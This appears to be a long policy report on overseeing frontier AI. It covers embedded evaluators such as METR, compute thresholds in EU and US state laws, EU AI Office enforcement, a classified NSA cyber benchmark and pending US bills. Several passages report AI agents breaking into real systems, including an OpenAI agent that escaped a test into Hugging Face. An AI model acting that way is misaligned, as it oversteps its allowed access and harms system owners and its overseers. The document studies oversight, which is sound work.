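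### Six desks at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". A Japanese news article, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company has given them hardware and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes about risk, but it can require narrow redactions.

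This was a real concession. In May METR had written that it hoped to replace the general veto with a right to redact, and within six months it had done so. But the right to redact may matter more than the veto. Anthropic never vetoed any of the reviews described here, and doing so would have been embarrassing. It did, however, redact most of the key evidence from the November assessment, which was still published. How useful the new terms are depends on what the company counts as narrow.

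Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, since some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators therefore see the information on the public's behalf and report their conclusions.

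There is good evidence that this can work, from before METR's team had published anything. In July, Anthropic found that its models had broken into real systems three times. In August, while assembling records of cybersecurity tests to share with METR, it noticed a set that it had missed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that these records contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. METR had not discovered the fourth incident, but Anthropic might have missed it for much longer if nobody outside had asked for the files.

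OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A short delay matters more for AI than for most products, because a company may have replaced a model by the time a report on it appears. The agreed scope also limits assessors, who may need OpenAI's permission to investigate a problem they find outside it.

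### How the evaluators compare with bank examiners

Anthropic's comparison of METR's staff to resident bank examiners fits best in where they sit and what they read.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Examiners at US national banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | All of the bank's affairs |
| Basis for the access | The company's agreement | The company's agreement | Federal law |
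| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic can redact | The assessors publish, and OpenAI can redact or ask for a delay | Reports are confidential |
| If somebody refuses to answer | No legal power to compel | No legal power to compel | Can question officers under oath |
| If they find a danger | Can report it | Can report it | The agency can order changes, fine the bank or remove executives |

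The public usually learns more from METR than from a bank examiner. METR publicly reported that Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold, while an examiner with a comparable finding would have told the bank's board, and depositors might never have heard of it. Legal powers don't guarantee an examiner's attention, as the London Whale trades showed, but an examiner's finding can force a bank to act. If METR decided that a model was too dangerous to use, Anthropic could disagree and keep using it, and METR could do little except publish its reasons, without whatever the company redacted.

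METR now does some of the measurement and can make an informed challenge, but Anthropic still sets the threshold and decides what to do about the result.

### Is METR independent?

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. The companies give it access to models and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic says an evaluator needs to be independent, which means not depending financially or operationally on the company it assesses. METR meets the financial requirement more easily than the operational one, because nobody can study an unreleased model without its owner's permission.

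Critics worry that evaluators who need to be invited back will be lenient, and METR has provided some evidence for this. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment involving several companies, METR admits that its need for good working relationships affected the process and some of its judgments. It gave participants the option to withdraw silently and was slow to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

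These choices all favour the companies, though most are defensible individually. A careful reviewer should drop a claim she can't defend, and the companies might not have taken part without an easy way to withdraw. But customers and legislators would very much like a comparison between developers. METR did send participants its draft a week early as a notice, not a request for approval, and it stands by what it published.

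Evaluators and AI companies have social as well as practical ties. Few people know how to evaluate the most capable models, and many of those who do have worked for or alongside the people who build them. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, used to work at OpenAI. Such experience helps evaluators ask the right questions, but it can also make them more inclined to believe the answers they get.

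METR's record doesn't show whether it is a tough evaluator or a deferential one. Its May and October reviews contain blunter criticism than a company would want from a friendly assessor, but METR ended up agreeing with Anthropic's risk rating in both, as it did in the 2025 pilot and the November review. If the risk was in fact low, either kind of evaluator would have agreed. Only a case in which the risk was high, or in which METR thought it was and Anthropic did not, would distinguish the two.

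The small number of staff is a simpler problem. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's time, which is not much for examining how an entire company does its research. Secrecy also leaves fewer colleagues inside METR who could catch a mistake. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the most restricted level only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a code name. This rule protects the companies' secrets and probably makes them more willing to share.

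Evaluators would have no right to stay inside AI companies even if more donations paid for more of them. Anthropic and OpenAI offered evaluators this access voluntarily, and a company that dislikes a report can choose a different evaluator next time or offer less access. A draft bill in Congress would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so a developer could no longer decide whom to let in.

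## Laws that count computing power and leave the tests to companies

Outside evaluators work inside AI companies by invitation, but the law now requires some of those companies' safety work. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have laws that require developers of the largest models to assess severe dangers and document how they manage them. All four laws define which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring, gives the threshold as 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act and 10^26, ten times as many, in the three states.

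### Why legislators chose compute

Legislators wanted to cover models with dangerous abilities, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and experts often disagree about the results afterwards. A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will need, because it has to pay for the chips. More computing power has generally produced more capable models. Few organisations can afford the largest runs, so a high computing threshold spares universities and small firms.

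The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* would require the state's attorney general to consider whether a definition lets developers tell before training that the law will cover them, how easily the question can be settled, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but less well on verification. Even METR, which had Anthropic's cooperation, could not directly check the company's compute estimates in 2025.

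Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct it. The total is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

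6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25.

The model is well above the European threshold and at about a third of the American one. To reach 10^26 operations with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. Further training that used 1.8 times as much computing power as the first stage would also be enough, since California and the Massachusetts bill count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

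In the EU, crossing the threshold creates only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", the category with the heaviest duties. The developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in that category, and the European Commission can add a model to it that used less computing power. The states made their threshold part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is outside their laws however dangerous it is.

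### What the number misses

Compute measures what a developer put into a model, which is an increasingly poor guide to what the model can do. If better methods made each unit of computing three times as productive every year, a developer could match the 3.6 × 10^25 model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations after one year. After two years it would need only 4 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model reason for longer when somebody uses it, which adds nothing to the training total.

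Critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, argued that a fixed computing threshold could come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones that had reached worrying capabilities with less computing power (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, as chemical plants could by using slightly less of a solvent.

The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California a state department reviews the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The Massachusetts attorney general would have the same advisory role. The Commission can therefore act faster, though with less democratic debate about which companies the law should cover.

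A separate 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper expressed doubt that regulators could keep such triggers up to date and proposed regulating large developers as businesses, much as governments regulate banks and insurers. The states have partly adopted this approach. According to KPMG (2026), all three define a "large frontier developer" as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue and require it to publish a safety framework. The definition covers a rich company that trains efficiently only if it has also trained, or begun training, at least one model above 10^26 operations.

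### The European Code of Practice

Developers of systemic-risk models can meet their European duties by signing a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, or by showing compliance in another way. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes a framework much like those that Anthropic and OpenAI had already written. For each danger, the developer defines risk tiers, such as levels of a capability, and explains how it will tell which tier a model has reached. It then runs evals, adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

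The developer also has to send the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the invented water eval, the office could ask why the developer set its threshold at 50, why none of the tasks involved tricking an employee, and whether anybody had tried to get past the filter. But the Code sets no pass mark, so the AI Office has to show that a developer's judgment is bad without an official standard to compare it with.

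*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper by Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), pointed out that these evals had no quality standards. Meta, for example, had tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but not how it would behave after someone cheaply removed its safeguards with extra training. Anyone could do this because Meta let people download the model. The test result could therefore be accurate and still reveal little about the danger. Paskov and her co-authors wanted a group of independent researchers to maintain standards for validity and make sure others could repeat the tests.

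### What the AI Office has done

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

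Enforcement of the AI Act began soon after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency. Ten days after the Commission confirmed this, its spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their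 house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, explains that the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the OpenAI agent had escaped from a test. If the exemption applies, the AI Office has the least authority over unreleased models, which are the ones developers understand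 least.

The office's only known enforcement so far has been to send companies questions. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is little more than one person for each company that received questions, and German bank supervisors had struggled with models that were much easier to check.

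### When may a regulator demand an eval?

The AI Office also has to justify the tests it demands, because EU law requires every measure to be proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), a Policy Forum article in *Science*, sets out three conditions that a required eval must meet. It must be suitable, meaning that it is at least minimally effective at serving the law's purpose and that the regulator applies it consistently. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would achieve the same result. And it must be balanced, meaning that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

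Suppose the AI Office wants to know whether a model could help novices produce a dangerous virus. A quick quiz would be cheap but might be unsuitable, because Anthropic's models passed most such tests and the question remained open. A laboratory trial might cost €2 million and take four months. If having experts grade the model's instructions would be just as informative, the trial is unnecessary.

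If no equally good alternative exists, the office still has to weigh the burden. Say it thinks there is a 1-in-50 chance that the model is dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model would do €1 billion of damage, and that the trial would reveal the danger in time half the time. The expected benefit is

0.02 × 0.5 × €1 billion = €10 million,

five times the direct cost. If the chance of danger is 1 in 1,000, the benefit falls to €500,000 and the trial looks excessive. But the office wants the trial precisely because it doesn't know that chance, and the company, which knows more, has an interest in a low estimate.

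The necessity test resembles the least-burdensome rule that defeated the American asbestos ban. It is easier for a regulator to meet, because a less burdensome alternative counts only if it is equally effective, and European courts leave regulators some discretion over complex technical judgments. But Mougán and colleagues warn that no settled method exists for deciding when an eval is proportionate, so regulators may demand too little or too much. A company that wanted to resist could dispute the choice of test, and the dispute could last longer than the test itself.

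### Three state laws and a fourth proposal

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires a large developer to publish its safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. New York passed its RAISE Act that December and amended it in March 2026 to match California's law closely, as IAPP's *The new frontier* describes. Illinois followed in July. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, describes the three laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

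The main difference is in who checks the company.

| Law | Status | Who checks the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | The state receives incident reports, but nobody routinely audits compliance |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 | A state oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 | An independent auditor, every year |
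| Massachusetts Senate bill | Not yet law | An auditor every year and an evaluator every 120 days |

New York's law also applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* says this limit may help the law survive a constitutional challenge, since courts can strike down state laws that burden trade between states.

An Illinois auditor will check whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. According to *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York had passed a similar audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, while trade groups objected that there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards. The Center calls this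 argument weak, and the delay until 2028 partly answers it by giving auditors time to organise. But agreed standards may take longer, and without them an auditor can certify that a company has followed its policy even if that policy is reckless.

The Massachusetts Senate tried to fill that gap in July 2026 with an amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026). It would require an outside evaluator to assess each catastrophic risk independently, review the company's latest risk report and state any disagreement with it. The evaluator would see unredacted documents and the company's most capable models, and would be entitled to reasonable answers to its questions. The risk report would have to contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion, a standard that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees would probably not have met.

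The Massachusetts Senate's press release *Economic Development Bill* (2026) describes the provision as "in-depth, independent safety testing every four months". The amendment requires an assessment that takes the model's capabilities into account, so an evaluator might satisfy it mostly by reading the company's results. The company would choose the evaluator and could pay it, but the payment terms could not depend on the findings. The company could redact trade secrets from the published report, and Anthropic might well have defended its cuts to METR's November assessment on that ground. But the evaluator would be legally required to say whether redactions to the company's own risk report were appropriate.

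The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves gaps. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, but it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or escapes control. An attack on a town's water supply might not count if a criminal directed the model through it step by step.

The provision may never become law. It is part of an economic development bill, and the House version contains nothing on frontier AI (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since 30 July, and it expires if they do not finish by 5 January 2027. The House majority leader doubts that the chambers will finish every bill now in negotiation (Lisinski, 2026, *Lower your expectations*).

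Anthropic supports the provision, while Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. OpenAI wrote to the negotiators in August that Massachusetts should copy Illinois instead. OpenAI has a fair point that different rules in every state would be confusing. But Anthropic and OpenAI both already allow independent evaluations, so part of the dispute is presumably over whether they should remain free to stop allowing them.

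### Trust, and then verify

California relies on companies to design their own risk practices and on the state to check their claims. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach on the grounds that companies have most of the expertise, and that a government may entrench bad rules if it acts too early but may act too late if it waits. It argues that requiring disclosure produces evidence for better rules later.

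Ziosi and her co-authors also want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. They consider the level of detail in a company's framework an important choice that has yet to be made. Two people who worked on or advised the report have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, and another to California's emergency management agency. Such moves are hard to avoid when so few people understand the subject, but they mean that the same small group helps write the frameworks, the laws and the enforcement guidance.

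A stronger proposal, the Assure Act, came a month later. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

### A legal handle or private rules made law?

On a hopeful view, these laws give the state some legal authority over tests that used to be a company's private business. In February 2026, Anthropic could drop its implied promise to pause without breaking any law, because it had never adopted the promise as a binding rule. But a developer that publishes a framework under SB 53 and then ignores it can face a penalty. The Massachusetts bill, which borrows SB 53's official title, would fine a company up to $1 million the first time it broke its own framework and up to $3 million after that. It would also penalise materially false statements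 about catastrophic risk and require companies to publish a justification for any important change to their frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* predicts that such disclosure will provide information that later policy will need.

A sceptic would reply that legislators have mostly written the companies' own practices into law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, European and company rules, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that more modest ones modelled on industry practice passed. Penalising developers for breaking their own rules also encourages them to write vague ones. If a developer promises to delay any model that scores above 50 on the water eval, it breaks the law by releasing one that scores 52. A developer that promises only to "consider the results carefully" can release a model that scores 90, probably without breaking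 the law, and then tell customers that it meets the state's safety requirements.

The sceptical view is more accurate for the American states, at least until Illinois audits begin, and even those audits will accept the company's thresholds. The hopeful view has more support in Europe, because the AI Office can run its own evals and take a model off the market. No one yet knows whether the office will ever overrule a company's judgment that a risk is acceptable. Such a decision would be much harder to defend in court than a fine for withholding documents.

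Legislators had a good reason not to write the tests into law. Evals go out of date within months, so a statute that named specific ones would soon require tests that every model passed. Bank regulators could set fixed rules for trading models in 1996 because daily results would expose a bad forecast. AI developers have no similar check on their forecasts of catastrophes. But a law can assign the burden of proof without specifying tests. It could require every developer above the computing threshold to strengthen its safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, as Anthropic once required of itself.

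## The US government's classified benchmark

American states leave the testing of AI models to the companies that build them. The federal government tests some models before release, but only when the developer agrees. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new test with a secret pass mark and put the head of an intelligence agency in charge of setting that mark.

### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. In August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports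 that CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI a version of their model with the safeguards weakened or removed. In the invented water eval, the filter stopped nine attackers in ten, so testing the model through the filter would mostly measure the filter. Testing without the filter shows what the model could do for the tenth attacker, or for a thief who copied the model and ran it unfiltered. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where staff can use secret knowledge of real attacks.

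NIST says the agreements are for sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government up to date on what AI can do. CAISI can't use them to stop a release, so a developer could receive an alarming result and release the model the next day.

### An order prompted by one model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at exposing software vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from the public. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the administration afterwards. For months, officials had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI and had dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Concern about Mythos led to the new order, according to AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026).

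Much of the bargaining was over how long the government could examine a model. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. Trump postponed the order and signed it on 2 June with a 30-day limit. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the change as "the AI industry's latest victory". Thirty days is a long time for a company whose competitors release new models every few weeks. It is probably enough for a cyber test run on computers but would be far too short for a laboratory trial of whether a model helps novices to grow a virus.

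Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury, the War Department and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a classified benchmark of models' advanced cyber capabilities. A model that reaches the threshold, which is also classified, becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. These partners get the model early partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can find and repair flaws in their own systems. The public may therefore have to wait considerably longer than 30 days.

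A capability test can catch a small, efficiently trained model that the computing thresholds in state laws would miss. But although a developer can measure its own computing power, it has to ask the government how its model scores on a test the developer has never seen.

The order also directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The waterworks of the town in the water eval might then be able to find the flaw in its control software before any attacker could use the model to look for it. The town would still have no say in whether or when the company released the model.

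The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite that section to require a licence, but Congress could still create a licensing requirement, and agencies keep any powers they have under other laws. Companies may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. TechTarget notes that nobody yet knows how voluntary the review will be for companies that work for federal agencies or are bidding to. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the arrangement "voluntary in form" but stresses how much machinery it creates.

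### What the head of the NSA decides

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. Its director has most of the authority over the measurement.

| Decision | Who holds it under the order |
|---|---|
| Choosing the measure | Three departments, with the NSA director acting for the War Department |
| Running it | The NSA, according to Ropes & Gray |
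| Setting the threshold | The NSA director, after consulting other officials |
| Acting on the result | The developer, which decides whether to offer access and when to release |
| Challenging it | Nobody outside the government has a formal way to do so |

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a critique by Mingyan Liu, objects that the director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The order is slightly ambiguous about the second role, because it tells the departments to determine the threshold and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which could mean the threshold alone. But someone has to compare each model with the threshold, and the order names nobody else.

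Liu worries that no outsider with the right expertise could catch a mistake. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 60, and a model can solve 55% of tasks of this kind. It would score 60 or more by chance about 18% of the time. A developer told that its model had scored exactly 60 could ask for a second run, but one told only that its model was covered would not know there was anything to dispute. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide how much a company learns.

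If the NSA wrongly decides that a model is covered, the developer loses at most a few weeks by taking part. The opposite mistake matters more, because hospitals and utilities may get no warning before the model reaches people who want to attack them. The agency also has its own interests, since a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to spies as well as to people who fix them. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but leaves those limits to the framework that officials were to design.

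Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and the necessary staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services. NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners. At present, a utility that doesn't get early access can't find out what it lacked, and nobody can check whether a better-connected company got access first.

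This would be an improvement, but the centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of that department. They would probably report a scoring error, since correcting one would cause little embarrassment, but they would find it harder to tell the director that his threshold was indefensible. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days, though Liu thinks the added time and cost are manageable.

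Even a perfect version of this test would measure only cyber capabilities. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave, and a benchmark of how well a model breaks into computers would not have detected that problem.

### The case for secrecy

The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified, but there are good reasons for it. Testers need realistic weaknesses to find out whether a model can break into a power company, and some of the most realistic are weaknesses nobody has repaired yet. Publishing those would help attackers. Publishing tasks based on the NSA's methods, or on what it knows about foreign hackers, would reveal that information too. A foreign intelligence service could also use published scores to identify the model most worth stealing.

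Secrecy also makes the test harder to game, so its scores are less subject to Goodhart's law. Developers can't train a model on tasks they have never seen, whether to raise or lower its score, and they can't aim just below a threshold they don't know.

These arguments are strongest for the tasks and reasonably strong for the threshold and the scores. They don't justify concealing how many models the government has tested, how many it has designated, how it checks its scoring, or what a developer can do about an error. Bank examiners keep their reports confidential too, but the capital ratios that banks must meet are public, and a bank can contest a formal order in court.

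Secrecy also removes the protection that Porter thought strict rules gave distrusted officials. The NSA may be following its rule scrupulously, but outsiders would have to take its word for that, much as they would if the director relied on his own judgment. This is unsurprising on Porter's account, because an agency whose standing depends on knowing things others don't has less need to justify itself through a public procedure.

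The order gave officials until 1 August to develop the benchmark and design the voluntary framework under which companies would use it. The administration did not publish the framework. The case for secrecy is weaker for the framework than for the benchmark, because the terms on which a company hands over a model need not reveal how to attack a power grid. Publishing those terms could show what the government may do with a model during the 30 days and how it protects the developer's secrets.

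Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often challenges the executive branch in court, has sued. The order creates no right enforceable against the government, so a challenger has to rely on another law. The usual one for obtaining documents is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold properly classified information but generally requires them to release the parts they can separate from it. Under the Act, a judge could let the benchmark stay secret and still order the government to disclose ordinary terms of the framework.

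### The September accord

On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to study the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

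The same day, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill on access to models before release. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the White House meeting and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups had written to the Senate asking for mandatory, independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies" (ARI, 2026). They cited recent break-ins by AI agents as evidence that companies could not be left to write their own rules.

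Unlike the June order, which is about a model's abilities, the accord is about a company's management, so an auditor could find that a company's controls were working as designed without measuring what its models can do. The two arrangements also cover different sets of companies. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements, while Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord.

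*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that the White House published in December. Each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, then put minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The company writes these standards itself and can finish them up to a month after the auditor is hired. There is no deadline for finishing the audit. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates with the companies, so intelligence officials now lead both the accord and the secret benchmark.

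### Who could stop a release?

Under the order and the accord, only the developer can formally stop a release. By early December, there were three proposals in Congress to change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ on who tests models and what must happen before release.

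Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. In a statement supporting the original bill, collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules, and that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work better if the verifiers were accountable for real-world results. Verifiers are hard to hold accountable for catastrophes, because one that wrongly approves a model may collect fees for years before anything happens.

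Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses independent verifiers, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the voluntary review has become close to a licence, which the June order does not authorise. A formal licence would then have an advantage even for developers, because a company can normally challenge an agency's refusal in court but can do little about an official's private hint that it should wait.

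The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

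Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would not have required evaluators to have a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic later called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

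| | Who tests the model | Who could stop a release | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | The NSA, if the developer agrees | The developer | Its own judgment |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government | The model is dangerous, with no binding federal standard to compare it with |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The government | The developer has not obtained approval |
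| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | The government has shown an imminent catastrophic risk |

The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft differ most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was when OSHA tried to limit benzene. Suppose good experts put the chance that a model will cause a disaster killing 10,000 people at anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to satisfy the regulator before releasing the model, and the regulator could wait for better evidence. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to satisfy a judge to stop the release. At the top of the range, the expected loss is 200 lives, about as many as the EPA thought its asbestos ban would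 save. But a judge could reasonably decide that a disaster with a 2% chance of happening is not imminent, and the release would go ahead.

In May 2025, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk was low. By contrast, its draft bill would require the government to show that the risk was high and that the harm was close. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. He reads it as a victory for the company's business interests.

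A serious argument for involving a court is that an official who can block any model could use that power to punish a company that has criticised the President, or to protect a favoured competitor. A judge has to hear both sides and give reasons. But judicial review could come after the government has halted a release, with a short deadline for the judge to confirm or lift the halt, so this argument doesn't require the government to prove imminent catastrophe first. A company that has to wait two weeks loses some sales, but if it lets people download the model during that time, no court can get every copy back.

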